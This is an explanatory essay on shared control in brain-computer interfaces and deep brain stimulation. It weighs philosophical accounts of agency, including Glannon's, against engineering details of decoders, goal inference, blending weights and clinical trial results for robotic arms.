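# Shared Control Between User and Machine: Is Agency Distributed or Governed by Human Intention Alone?

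## Who acts when a person and a machine control a movement together

A brain–computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into commands for a device, such as a computer cursor, a wheelchair or a robotic arm. Most users have lost the use of their limbs through an injury to the brain or spinal cord. Brain signals are often too noisy to steer a robotic arm well, so engineers add software that supplies part of the movement. In this arrangement, called shared control or shared autonomy, the user and the machine both help determine what the device does. Philosophers disagree about who acts when the arm moves. Some think the person acts and the machine assists, while others think agency is distributed between them.

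Suppose an injury has left a woman unable to move her arms or legs. She has a small grid of electrodes in her motor cortex, the region that controls voluntary movement, and a robotic arm beside her wheelchair. When she tries to reach for a cup, the electrodes record the activity in her motor cortex. A decoder, the software in a BCI that estimates from brain signals what the user is trying to do, converts this activity into a direction and speed for the robotic hand. The estimate is rough, and if the arm relied on it alone, the hand would wobble and might miss the cup. A camera therefore locates the cup, and another program adjusts the hand's path towards it, turns the wrist and sets the fingers to the width of the handle. The hand then brings the cup to her mouth and she drinks.

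The woman is invented, but the technology exists. Downey, Weiss and colleagues (2016), in *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance*, combined brain control of a robotic arm with vision-guided robotics for grasping. The system in *Vision-aided brain–machine interface training system for robotic arm control and clinical application* used a depth camera to find possible targets and corrected the decoded velocity so that the arm moved as the user intended. Two people with cervical spinal cord injuries trained with it. Other designs give the user less control over the movement. *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) describes one in which the user picks an object or a goal and the robot carries out the sequence.

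Deciding who moved the cup requires distinguishing intention, agency, autonomy and the sense of agency. An intention is a mental state that represents a goal or plan and commits a person to acting on it. The woman may want a drink all morning without intending to reach for one. Agency, as the philosopher Walter Glannon defines it in his work on brain devices, is the capacity to form plans of action and carry them out. In *Neuromodulation, Agency and Autonomy*, Glannon (2013) distinguishes it from autonomy, the capacity to reflect on the mental states that move one to act and to endorse them as one's own. If a compulsion she hated drove the woman to pick up the cup forty times an hour, she would still be forming and carrying out plans, but not autonomously. The sense of agency is the feeling of causing and controlling an action, and it may be mistaken. She may feel that she guided the hand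 all the way when the software did most of the guiding, or feel like a spectator when the movement closely followed her signal.

The other technology in this debate is deep brain stimulation (DBS), which electrically stimulates a brain region through implanted electrodes to relieve symptoms, such as the motor symptoms of Parkinson's disease. Doctors have also tried it for obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe depression. DBS and BCIs are both neuroprostheses, devices connected to the nervous system that restore or replace a lost function. A BCI starts from an intention the user already has and, as Glannon notes, requires considerable conscious effort, whereas a stimulator for depression acts on the circuits from which moods and motives arise and requires nothing of the patient once it is on. The cup example therefore raises mainly a question about agency, but stimulation for psychiatric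 illness raises at least as serious a question about autonomy.

### The standard view of agency

Wittgenstein asked what remains when one subtracts the fact that someone's arm goes up from the fact that she raises it. A sleeper whose arm jerks upward when somebody tickles her has not raised it. The most widely accepted answer, known as the standard view of agency, is that a movement is an action when the agent's intention causes it in the right way. Donald Davidson gave this view its modern form in 1963, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action* recounts. He initially described the cause as a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and only later came to think that intentions play a separate part.

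The words "in the right way" are needed because a person's desire or intention can cause a movement that the person does not perform. Davidson's example is a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire caused him to lose hold of the rope, but he did not let go on purpose. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and such chains are easy to construct with a BCI. Suppose the woman intends to reach for the cup once her guests have sat down. The prospect of spilling coffee in front of them agitates her, and the decoder misclassifies the agitation as an attempt to reach. The arm then fetches the cup without her performing the movement, even though her intention caused it.

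Philosophers have proposed several repairs to the standard view, with different implications for an ordinary, successful reach. Alfred Mele suggests that the intention must be the proximate cause of the action. Taken strictly, this counts against the woman being the agent, since a decoder and a grasping program stand between her intention and the cup. But nerves and spinal circuits also stand between anyone's intention and their arm. Others require the movement to be sensitive to changes in the situation and in what the agent knows, which the climber's slackening grip was not. Whether the woman's reach meets this condition depends on how the arm is designed. If she notices that the cup is her brother's and turns towards her own, the arm will turn too if it keeps following her signal, but not if it completes every grasp once it has begun.

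Harry Frankfurt also required the agent to guide the movement while it is happening, not merely start it. This requirement is the hardest to apply to the cup example, because the software has taken over part of the guidance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, nobody denies that agents frequently initiate what they do, but Kieran Setiya argues that guidance without initiation can be enough for intentional agency. The woman's reach is closer to the reverse case, since she initiates it but provides only part of the guidance, and the standard view does not settle how large her part must be.

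A further difficulty is that none of the woman's limbs moves when the robotic arm lifts the cup, whereas Davidson held that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature". In a recent trial, a man with tetraplegia drank from a cup with his own hand. The Brighter Side of News' *Brain implant helps paralyzed man move his hand and feel touch again* explains that a decoder used signals from ten implanted electrodes to choose between three commands (open, close and rest); stimulation of his forearm muscles and a brace with artificial tendons then worked his fingers. He moved his body, with help, and she did not, although the two seem to have done much the same thing. A defender of the standard view can count the robotic arm as part of her body. Glannon's notion of extended embodiment, the incorporation of a device into the user's experience of their own body, suggests this reply.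 Alternatively, the defender can drop the requirement of a bodily movement and count any movement with the right history as an action.

People with healthy arms do not choose the angle of the wrist or the spread of the fingers when they grasp something, so the woman can be the one who grasped even though she did not choose them either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency*, defenders of the standard view hold that automatic motor routines fill in such details in the service of a person's goals. The same event is intentional under the description "picking up the cup" but not under "turning the wrist ten degrees", and it is her action under both. A sceptic will reply that her old motor routines were her own, developed through a childhood of reaching for things, whereas the grasping program came from a laboratory. Much of the dispute depends on whether that difference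 in origin matters.

### Four claims about the cup

People who say that control is shared may have any of four claims in mind:

1. The woman and the machine both contribute causally to the movement (shared causation).
2. Both of them regulate the movement, by monitoring it and correcting it as it goes (shared regulation).
3. The machine, or the whole system of woman and machine, is an agent (machine or joint agency).
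4. Responsibility for what happens does not rest with the woman alone (divided responsibility).

Shared causation is close to trivial, and it can hold without shared control, planning or blame. Without the camera and the grasping program, the arm goes wherever the decoder sends it. The machine still contributes causally, because its motors lift the cup. But nothing in the machine compares the position of the hand with the position of the cup. If the decoded signal drifts to the left of the handle, the hand drifts left too, and only the woman, watching it, can bring it back. Nothing in the arm forms a plan either. And if the arm works as it should and she uses it to throw the coffee at her brother, she is to blame, just as she would have been before her accident.

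With the camera and the program back in place, regulation is shared as well, because the machine now detects and corrects errors, sometimes before she has noticed them. Correcting errors is not enough for agency, since a thermostat does it too and few people suppose that a thermostat makes plans. The grasping program carries out part of a plan that she made. A robot that found the cup empty and went to fill it unasked would be a harder case, because whether it counts as an agent depends on what a philosopher requires of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several views. For an instrumentalist such as Daniel Dennett, it is appropriate to ascribe beliefs and goals to a thing whenever doing so yields good predictions of its behaviour, and on that test there is no obvious obstacle to artificial agents. Realists require internal states that really represent the world and the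 thing's goals, and it is far from obvious that artificial systems have them. Barandiaran and colleagues propose a notion of minimal agency that includes bacteria, but it requires self-maintenance through metabolism, which rules out every robotic arm.

The whole system might be an agent even if the machine is not. Philosophers who study people acting together, say by carrying a piece of furniture, dispute whether such agency is anything more than the agency of the individuals. Most of them assume that the partners are already agents. With the woman and her arm, it is unclear whether the arm is an agent, so the analogy helps less than it first appears to.

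People can share responsibility for what the arm does even if the arm is not an agent. Suppose its fingers close too hard, the cup breaks and hot coffee scalds a visitor. The engineer who set the grip force and a clinic that skipped a calibration may each share the blame, but blaming them doesn't imply that the arm is an agent. Something can also act without being responsible. A cat that knocks the cup off the table acts in an ordinary sense, though nobody holds it morally accountable.

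### Tools, gaps and networks

On the instrumental view of technology, devices are tools that serve human purposes. A tool may do work that people can't do by hand, but the action still belongs to the person who uses it.

In the compensatory view, which applies this to neuroprostheses, the device only fills a gap between the user's intention and the movement. The woman's injury broke the causal chain from her brain to her hand, and the electrodes, decoder and arm restore it.

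Distributed agency is the claim that agency belongs to a network of people, machines and programs rather than to any one person in it. On this view, the reach for the cup comes from the woman, the decoder, the grasping program and the people who built and maintain the equipment, and it is a mistake to look for one real agent among them.

The compensatory view is an application of the instrumental view, though it can sound like a moderate alternative to it. If a device fills a gap in the woman's ability to act, the action remains hers only if the device serves her purposes, and is therefore a tool. The compensatory view also borrows from the standard view of agency, because the gap is between intention and movement. One could hold the instrumental view and reject the compensatory one, for instance by thinking that an implant is a tool but alters the brain in ways that go well beyond filling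 a gap. But one could not sensibly hold the compensatory view without the instrumental one. The rival of both is distributed agency, which its advocates call hybrid agency when the device connects directly to the brain.

All sides accept shared causation. Someone who takes the compensatory view can also accept much shared regulation, as long as the user controls the overall goal and has the final say. Glannon himself speaks of shared control and argues that BCIs supplement the user's mental states without replacing them. The two sides disagree about agency, but they obscure this disagreement when one treats proof of shared regulation as proof of joint agency, or the other treats the user's responsibility as proof that she alone acted.

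### Which evidence bears on which claim

Engineering tests can settle shared causation and most of shared regulation. Researchers can switch the assistance off and compare what the hand does, or move the cup in mid-reach and see whether the correction comes from the decoded signal or from the program. *Vision-aided brain–machine interface training system for robotic arm control and clinical application* reports that, in a similar test with four possible targets, the system's correction significantly improved the arm's distance error to the intended target compared with the unintended ones. This is good evidence that the software regulated the path, but it doesn't show whether the software was an agent, since a thermostat also regulates without being one.

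Experiments on the sense of agency and users' own reports are evidence about what users experience. Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface*, cite earlier user studies in which switching between the user's commands and the robot's reduced the sense of agency and caused frustration. Such findings are important for designing an arm, and they bear on autonomy in Glannon's sense, since a user who experiences the arm as an intruder is unlikely to endorse what it does as her own. They are only indirect evidence about machine or joint agency, because a user can feel that she produced a movement when she did not, or that she did not when she did. Zhang, Dossa and colleagues (2026), in *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation*, found high engagement among 18 healthy participants who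 selected objects by gaze and actions by imagined movement, in tasks that included drinking. People who cannot pick up a cup unaided may feel differently about a robot's help.

Deciding whether the machine, or the user and machine together, is an agent requires both facts about the machine and a theory of what agency requires. The most relevant fact is whether the machine sets goals or only pursues the ones it receives. Measurements can help establish such facts, but the theory has to be defended by argument.

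The evidence on divided responsibility comes from observers' judgements, which psychologists can collect, and from court decisions. Both show how people assign blame. Whether they assign it rightly depends partly on who could have foreseen and prevented the harm. For a broken cup and a scalded visitor, answering that requires engineering details: how hard the fingers closed, who set the limit, and whether the woman could have stopped them.

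## How working systems divide control

A brain-controlled arm repeats a control loop many times a second. Electrodes record the user's brain activity, a decoder turns it into a velocity command, and a second program estimates which object the user is reaching for. A blending rule combines the user's command with the machine's, the arm moves a little, and the user watches it and adjusts. Software can do part of the work at every step, including those that seem to be the user's alone.

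### From brain activity to a velocity

One of the two participants in the trials by Downey and colleagues was a 54-year-old woman with a degenerative disease of the nervous system. She had two 96-electrode grids in her motor cortex. Whenever the voltage at an electrode crossed a threshold, the computer counted a burst of activity in nearby neurons. It updated the counts every 30 milliseconds and smoothed them over 450 milliseconds, so the arm responded to roughly the last half-second of her brain activity.

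To turn the counts into movement, the researchers assumed that the activity at each electrode depends on the velocity she intends:

*f* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*v*₁ + *b*₂*v*₂ + *b*₃*v*₃ + *b*₄*v*₄

Here *f* is the square root of the firing rate, *v*₁ to *v*₃ are the hand's velocities in three dimensions, and *v*₄ is the speed at which the grip opens or closes. The *b*s are numbers that the computer estimates for each electrode during training. An electrode with a large positive *b*₁, for example, picks up more activity when she tries to move the hand to the right. The same electrode may also pick up more when she tries to raise the hand, so the decoder can infer little from one electrode, but nearly two hundred together narrow down the possibilities. The decoder in effect runs the equation backwards, from the firing rates to the four velocities.

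Four numbers are too few to specify every movement of an arm with seven joints and a three-fingered hand, so a computer worked out the torque for each joint. It also held the wrist in a neutral position throughout, even in the trials that counted as unassisted. *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (Muelling, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2015) gives the engineering details of the same system. In its "direct control" trials, software still kept the arm inside a safe workspace, steered the elbow away from obstacles and made the arm yield on contact. The "unassisted" trials therefore removed help with aiming and grasping but kept other automation.

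Systems that don't require surgery usually rely on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The skull and other tissue blur and weaken the signal (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026, *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*). EEG decoders make many stray errors, so engineers often have the device wait until several successive readings agree. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* (Padfield, Camilleri and colleagues, 2022) describes a robotic arm that moved only after five identical readings in a row, and another system that needed at least eight to switch from one command to the next. Such a filter affects whether and when the user's command takes effect, though it issues no commands itself.

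### Inferring the goal

To help with a reach, the machine needs an estimate of where the reach is going. The program that Muelling and colleagues built gets its estimate from the path of the hand. It assumes that people take fairly direct routes, so the more of a detour the path would be on the way to some object, the less likely that object is to be the goal:

probability of a goal ∝ prior probability × e^(−detour)

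The prior is the probability the program assigns to the goal before the hand moves. The detour is the distance covered so far plus the distance remaining to the object, minus the direct distance from the start to the object.

Suppose there are now two cups on the woman's table, A and B, each 40 centimetres from where the hand began. The hand has gone 20 centimetres and is 25 centimetres from A and 21 from B. Its route would therefore be 5 centimetres longer than a straight line to A, or 1 centimetre longer than a straight line to B. If the program measures distance in tens of centimetres, the two exponentials are e^(−0.5) = 0.61 for A and e^(−0.1) = 0.90 for B. Scaled to add up to one, they favour B by 0.6 to 0.4.

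Muelling and colleagues gave every object the same prior, so in their trials this evidence alone would have settled the matter in favour of B. But a program could also learn from experience. If the woman has drunk from cup A on four mornings out of five, it might start with a prior of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, multiplies each prior by the support from the signal:

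- Cup A: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32
- Cup B: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

The probability of A is 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or about 0.73, so the machine reaches for A even though her movements pointed to B. This is a sensible bet, because over many mornings the machine will fetch the right cup more often than a program that ignores her habits. But it will tend to fail on mornings when she wants something unusual.

She can still overrule the prior by continuing towards B. If each new reading favoured B by 0.6 to 0.4 and the readings were independent, the probability of A would fall to 0.54 after three readings and 0.44 after four. But readings a few hundredths of a second apart are not independent, and once the machine has begun to help, the path of the hand also reflects that help. In Muelling and colleagues' system, the machine's confidence grew as the hand progressed towards the goal, and the machine's own help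 produced some of that progress. The machine's help can therefore increase its confidence in a wrong guess.

How easily she can overrule the machine also depends on the unit in which the program measures detours. Whoever chooses that unit decides how much a small movement of hers counts against her habits. If the unit is a single centimetre, the same path favours B by 0.98 to 0.02, and B wins, with a probability of 0.93, despite the prior.

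Speech BCIs do the same with words. A decoder estimates from brain activity which sounds a person is trying to make, and many systems then apply a language model, a program that estimates how probable each word is after the words before it. Suppose a paralysed farmer tries to say "Has anyone seen my goat?" Based on the brain signal alone, the probability is 0.6 for "goat" and 0.4 for "coat". The language model assigns 0.8 to "coat" and 0.2 to "goat", because "coat" is more common in such sentences in the text it was trained on. Combining these as in the cup example gives "coat" a probability of 0.73, so the device produces "coat". Real systems compare whole sentences, and engineers set how much weight the language model has relative to the signal, but the principle is the same. A listener may find this error harder to catch than a hand that goes to the wrong cup, because the sentence still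 makes sense. It is also unclear whether the sentence is still the farmer's own.

### Blending the two commands

Once the machine has a goal, it can compute a velocity of its own. The commonest way of combining this with the user's velocity is a weighted sum, which Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give in this form:

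u = (1 − α) u_user + α u_machine

The arbitration weight α runs from 0, where the user has full control, to 1, where the machine has. Suppose the woman's decoded velocity is (10, 0), in centimetres per second: straight ahead, with no sideways movement. The machine's is (8, 6), which is just as fast but angles off towards the cup. With α = 0.6,

u = 0.4 × (10, 0) + 0.6 × (8, 6) = (4, 0) + (4.8, 3.6) = (8.8, 3.6)

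The hand moves mostly forwards, bending about 22 degrees towards the cup instead of the 37 it would under machine control alone.

Engineers can fix α in advance or let it vary with the situation. Downey and colleagues made it depend on the distance to the object. Around each block they defined a cone-shaped zone 25 centimetres long. Outside it the participant had full control of the hand's path. Inside it the machine's weight rose along an S-shaped curve as the hand approached the position for grasping. (They and Muelling and colleagues use α for the user's weight, the reverse of the rule above, so the figures here are converted.) Their formula gives these values along the centre of the cone:

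| Distance from the grasping position | Machine's weight (α) |
|---|---|
| 25 cm | 0.01 |
| 20 cm | 0.08 |
| 15 cm | 0.49 |
| 10 cm | 0.91 |
| 5 cm | 0.99 |
| 0 cm | 0.999 |

The user and the machine share control of the path about evenly at 15 centimetres, but just 5 centimetres later the machine has nine-tenths of the weight.

This weight applied only to the hand's movement through space, and control of the fingers was divided differently. Inside the cone, the software held the hand open and ignored any command to close it until the hand was in position. The hand then closed only if the participant commanded it to, so the participant still decided whether to grasp even when their weight on position had dropped to one in a thousand. After the grasp, the participant regained full control of the path, while a filter ignored brief commands to open the hand so that a momentary change in the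 signal would not make it drop the block.

A weight of 0.001 would also make it very hard for the user to pull the hand away from the wrong object. If the user commands a retreat at 10 centimetres per second, the blend passes on only a tenth of a millimetre per second. Muelling and colleagues added a separate rule that raised the user's weight when the user's and machine's commands differed greatly, so that the user could break away. The user's freedom may depend more on such an exception than on the ordinary value of α.

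The last step of the loop is feedback. Participants in these trials relied on sight alone, because the arm sent no touch signals to the brain. Healthy people use touch to adjust their grip without thinking. The software partly substituted for touch by making the arm squeeze the object with a constant force until the participant commanded a release.

### From emergency stops to planned grasps

Blending is one of several ways to share control. Padfield and colleagues reviewed 66 papers on EEG-controlled devices and grouped the shared-control systems by what the machine may do with the user's commands. In the least automated systems, sensors only pass information to the user. In some systems with obstacle avoidance, the machine alters the course, but the user's command always has some influence. In others, the user steers and a controller takes over only rarely, such as for an emergency stop.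 In the most automated systems, the user selects a goal and the controller does the rest.

One wheelchair in the review belongs to this last group. The user chose among 25 places in a room by imagining a movement of the left or right hand, which selected one half of the list. After five rounds, one place remained. The chair then planned the route, followed it and avoided obstacles by itself. Under the blending rule, α is 1 for the whole journey. With an emergency stop, α is 0 for hours and then 1 for a second. Averaging α over the day would make the emergency stop look negligible, even though it can prevent the user from going where she wants at the moment she most wants to.

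A person and a machine can also work in parallel on different parts of a task. For example, the person may position the hand while the machine turns it. Farhadi and colleagues list this separately from blending, but real systems mix the two. Downey's system blended the user's and computer's commands to set the arm's path, while the user alone closed the hand and the computer alone controlled the wrist, so no single number describes how they divided control.

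Grasping systems also differ in what the user can still stop. Downey and colleagues describe an earlier design, by Katyal and colleagues, in which the user steered the hand towards an object and, once it was close, an automatic grasp began that the user could not abort. In another design, by Vogel and colleagues, the user steered in two dimensions. The machine also carried out the grasp automatically, but the user had to send a separate signal to start each stage of taking a drink: grasping and lifting the bottle, tilting it, and putting it down again. Zeng and colleagues report that systems in which the machine takes over completely perform well, but that users preferred to have more control.

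Recent work has moved further towards letting the user name a goal. The 2026 editorial *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities* describes a system by Douglas and colleagues in which several users coordinated several robots, using anything from direct neural control to specifying an overall goal. Giving the robots more autonomy reduced the users' workload without reducing accuracy or efficiency. That is a good reason to build such systems, though users with a lighter workload may also have less say over how the job gets done.

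### What assistance added in trials

The Pittsburgh trials of Muelling, Downey and their colleagues are a decade old but still useful, because the researchers ran the same tasks with the assistance on and off without telling participants whether it was on. In the main task, adapted from a clinical test of arm function, the participant had two minutes to pick up an object and put it on a raised surface.

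Muelling and colleagues report that the first participant, a woman, failed all 15 attempts under direct control and succeeded in 13 of 15 with assistance. The second, a 28-year-old man with a spinal cord injury, grasped nothing in 15 attempts under direct control. With assistance he grasped the object in 13 of 15 attempts and completed the task in eight of those. Downey and colleagues included further sessions and found that the woman succeeded in 78 per cent of attempts with assistance and 22 per cent without, while the man succeeded in 46 per cent with assistance and none without. Two of the five sessions in the second paper also appear in the first, so it is not an independent replication.

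The improvement came mainly before the grasp, as the design would lead one to expect. With assistance, the woman's hand typically travelled 0.70 metres before first attempting a grasp, compared with 2.04 metres without it. Once she held the block and controlled the path again, the two conditions differed little. On average, some assistance was active for 49 per cent of a successful trial.

Both participants had unusually poor signals. The woman had once controlled the arm in ten dimensions, but after 31 months her electrodes had deteriorated and she could control only four. The man's electrodes were behind the motor cortex, mainly in an area that processes touch. Their results show that software can compensate for a weak signal, but they provide less evidence of how much it would help a user with a strong one.

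Assistance sometimes made things worse. In another task, the woman moved a block from one side of the table to the other as often as she could in two minutes. In one pair of rounds, she managed two transfers with assistance and six without. The arm had blocked the camera's view, or she had moved the block before the camera could find it again. In a later session, the researchers filtered out weak commands to release the block and asked her to adapt to the system by waiting until the camera had located the block. She then made four and seven transfers with assistance, compared with one and none without.

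The best-known recent result comes from Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. Participants wore an EEG cap, which requires no surgery, and an AI "copilot" with a camera inferred what they were trying to do. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes two tasks. Participants moved a cursor to eight targets, holding it on each for at least half a second, and used a robotic arm to move four blocks to designated positions. Three of the four participants had no motor impairment, and the fourth was paralysed from the waist down.

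According to Wang and colleagues, the copilot raised the rate at which participants hit targets by a factor of 2.1 for the healthy participants and 3.9 for the paralysed one. With the copilot, the paralysed participant succeeded in 93 per cent of his attempts at the robotic-arm task, which he could not complete without it. UCLA gives his time for the four blocks as about six and a half minutes.

These are large effects, but four people are a small sample, and the 3.9-fold figure comes from one of them. Eduardo Fernández, a neuroengineer who commented on the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), also pointed out that the tasks did not simulate daily life. This matters more for a copilot than for a plain decoder, because a copilot does best when it has few goals to choose from, and a kitchen has more of them than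 a screen with eight targets. The paralysed man was also not typical of the people who most need a robotic arm, since an injury that paralyses someone from the waist down normally spares the hands.

### How user and decoder learn from each other

The decoder first has to learn from examples of brain activity paired with the movements the person intended, but nobody can observe an intention directly. With a healthy animal, researchers can use actual movements instead, but a paralysed person can't make the movements they would need to record. In *Functional electrical stimulation and brain-machine interfaces for simultaneous control of wrist and finger flexion*, a monkey first did at least 375 trials of a target task with its hand while a computer recorded its brain activity and movements, and the first decoder learned from these recordings.

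Downey and colleagues trained their decoder in two steps. First, the computer moved the arm to a series of points, opening or closing the hand at each, while the participant watched and tried to control it. The researchers fitted an initial decoder to this session, assuming that the participant intended whatever the arm was doing. Then the participant used this decoder to steer the arm towards known targets, while the computer removed any part of the command that did not lead straight towards the target or away from it. The researchers used recordings from this second step to fit the final decoder, and adjusted its speed until the participant was satisfied with the balance between speed and accuracy. The experimenters had therefore decided what the participant's intentions were in the sessions used to train the decoder.

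The user learns as well. If the arm keeps drifting to the left, she will aim further to the right, perhaps without noticing. When the decoder is learning at the same time, both respond to the same error, and they can overshoot. Suppose the arm goes 20 degrees too far to the left. In each round the user corrects a fraction *p* of the error she sees and the decoder a fraction *q*. The error that remains is then

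new error = (1 − *p* − *q*) × old error

Suppose the arm is 20 degrees too far to the left. If the user and the decoder each correct the whole error at once, the arm ends up 20 degrees too far to the right, and it keeps alternating between the two sides in later rounds. If each corrects a quarter of the error, it shrinks from 20 degrees to 10, then 5, then 2.5. Real learning is less regular, but this example shows why a decoder that adapts faster is not always better. It may help to keep the decoder fixed for a while so the user can catch up, and Downey and colleagues kept the final decoder fixed for the rest of each day's session.

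When a user and a decoder adapt to each other, the arm can end up going straight to the target even though the user aims 10 degrees to the right of it and the decoder turns her command 10 degrees to the left. If she switched to a decoder with no error, she would miss to the right until she learned to aim straight. Advocates of distributed agency give some weight to the fact that her skill is partly specific to this decoder.

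Assistance can adapt even when the decoder doesn't. Robohub's *Long-term control of brain-computer interfaces by users with locked-in syndrome* (2017) describes a study by Saeedi and colleagues of one participant with incomplete locked-in syndrome, a state of almost complete paralysis. The participant steered a figure in a computer game by imagining left- or right-hand movements. A program estimated how long the next command would take to arrive and adjusted the game's speed to match. Performance stayed stable for several months without recalibration of the decoder. The program helped by giving the participant extra time, which the blending rule does not include.

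### What α measures

It is tempting to read α = 0.6 as meaning that the machine made 60 per cent of the movement and the woman 40 per cent, and from there to conclude that she was somewhat less than half of the agent. The numbers do not support even the first step. The blending rule is equivalent to

u = u_user + α (u_machine − u_user)

and with the velocities from before this gives (10, 0) + (−1.2, 3.6), which is again (8.8, 3.6). Described in this way, her command goes through in full and the machine adds a correction. The motors receive exactly the same signal under both descriptions, so her 40 per cent comes from the way the engineer chose to write the formula. And if the machine's velocity happens to equal hers, α makes no difference at all, and the arm moves as she commanded whether α is 0.01 or 0.99.

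A further problem is that the machine's command may depend on her earlier movements. Suppose the program gives both cups the same prior, so that only her movements determine which cup it selects. She has been heading for the left cup, and the machine's velocity is (8, 6). If she had been heading for the right cup, it would have been (8, −6), and the same momentary command from her would have moved the arm at (8.8, −3.6). Her command at this instant has no sideways component, so all the sideways movement comes from the machine's term, but her choice of cup determined its direction. Now suppose that the prior for the left cup is 0.8 again, and that she wants the right cup but her movements favour it only slightly. The two commands and α may be the same as before, but the arm is now taking her away from the cup she wants.

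A better test of her influence is to change what she intends and see whether the arm's destination changes too. Downey and colleagues came close to doing this with their second participant. They placed two blocks 10 centimetres apart and told him which one to lift, but did not tell the robot. With assistance he lifted the correct block in 22 of 24 trials and the wrong one in only one. Without assistance he succeeded in 11 of 24. Muelling and colleagues ran a similar task, with assistance only, in which he succeeded in 32 of 36 trials, and only one of the four failures came from a wrong inference about his goal. Although the machine had 99.9 per cent of the weight on the hand's position when the hand reached the block, his intention determined the outcome more reliably than when he had all the weight himself.

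This influence over which block the arm lifted does not amount to guidance of the whole movement. Frankfurt requires an agent to guide the movement while it is happening, and these figures leave open who guided the hand over the last 10 centimetres.

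## Glannon's account of shared control

In *Neuromodulation, Agency and Autonomy*, Glannon asks how someone can be the author of an action caused mostly or entirely by a device on the scalp or in the brain. The last ten centimetres of an assisted reach are a good example, although the interfaces he describes are simpler than the Pittsburgh system and only translate brain signals into movement. He thinks the person can still be the author, but that explaining why takes an account of autonomy. Autonomy requires more than authorship, because the woman could be the one who lifted the cup and still have acted under a compulsion she hated. Glannon wants to show that what people do with these devices can be their own in this fuller sense.

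### The argument

Glannon does not number his premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Agency depends on motor, cognitive and emotional abilities and on motivation, and illness or injury can weaken any of them.
2. Agency alone does not give a person control of her behaviour. She must also be autonomous.
3. She is autonomous if she can reflect critically on the mental states that move her to act (competency) and if, having reflected, she identifies with them or endorses them (authenticity).
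4. Ordinary action depends heavily on unconscious processes, and people are no less in control for that.
5. These processes can be artificial as well as natural. An artificial system will do, so long as its links to the brain circuits that produce behaviour work "in the right way".
6. Stimulators and BCIs compensate for impaired functions and complement the intact ones.
7. The devices therefore "do not supplant but supplement" the agent's mental states, and the person shares control with the device but remains the agent.

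In obsessive-compulsive disorder, a person can have competency without authenticity. A man who checks his stove thirty times before leaving the house has probably reflected a great deal on the urge to check, but he regards it as imposed on him, so it fails the test of authenticity. Glannon also concludes from the disorder that people can reflect too much. The man deliberates about things that others do automatically, and the deliberation stops him from doing them. Autonomy therefore needs some automatic behaviour, and stimulation that reduces the deliberation can increase autonomy.

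People have no direct access to the nerve signals that drive their muscles and notice only the sensory results. Similarly, a man with Parkinson's disease is not aware of his electrodes when he reaches for the salt. In *Philosophical reflections on therapeutic brain stimulation* (2014), Glannon adds that one can be in control without being aware of it.

This removes one reason for thinking that a stimulator takes control away from the patient, but it does not show that the patient has control, since a hypnotist's suggestion also works outside awareness. The argument therefore depends mainly on the premise that an artificial system will do if it connects "in the right way". The standard view of agency relies on the same phrase, which is no easier to explain here. Glannon reports that some patients with Parkinson's disease regained control of their movements but developed compulsive and addictive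 behaviour, because the electrodes also overstimulated parts of the brain's reward system. Acting on circuits that regulate behaviour therefore cannot be enough. His answer is that stimulation must keep the circuits neither overactive nor underactive. The right connection is then one that restores normal function, so somebody has to decide what counts as normal.

### The patient and the battery

One patient in a Toronto trial of DBS for depression improved so much that he went back to work and resumed his normal activities. His symptoms returned when the battery in his pulse generator ran down. He was relieved to have found the cause, and said, "I'm just happy it wasn't me, that it was the battery."

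Glannon thinks the patient was wrong about the cause of his symptoms, because they came from his disorder and the battery had only stopped suppressing them. This criticism seems slightly unfair. The disorder had been present all along, so it does not explain why the patient relapsed when he did. If that was what he wanted to explain, he was right to blame the battery.

Glannon is mainly interested in what the remark implies about the months when the patient was well. If he was well only while the electrodes worked, the electrodes seem to have replaced him as the real agent. He may have endorsed his new motives, but it is unclear what part he had in regulating their source. Glannon calls this a paradox because the electrodes restored the man's ability to motivate himself but also appear to undermine his autonomy.

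Glannon argues that the patient can perceive the stimulator as enabling him rather than replacing him. The device compensates for functions that the illness has impaired, and the threat to his autonomy comes from the illness, not the device.

The paradox depends on wrongly inferring that the device acted from the fact that the person could not have acted without it. Someone with an underactive thyroid who runs out of tablets may be unable to get out of bed, but nobody concludes that the tablets had been acting for her. Glannon himself compares stimulation for Parkinson's disease with levodopa, a drug that relieves the same motor symptoms.

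The patient's contribution matters more to the answer than what he can perceive, because people can be wrong about whether they are in control. Glannon points out that many people with severe depression keep enough motivation to seek treatment, and that those whom doctors judge suitable for DBS can understand it and consent to it. Stimulation may also enable them to respond to cognitive-behavioural therapy, in which they do much of the work themselves.

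Glannon does not state a test for telling supplementing from supplanting, but this suggests one, which is whether the patient would have behaved differently if he had judged differently. Suppose he had concluded that his job was making him miserable. If the stimulation would have given him the energy to resign, just as it gave him the energy to go back, it supplemented his judgement. A device that sent him to the office whatever he thought would have supplanted him.

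### Interfaces, stimulators and neurofeedback

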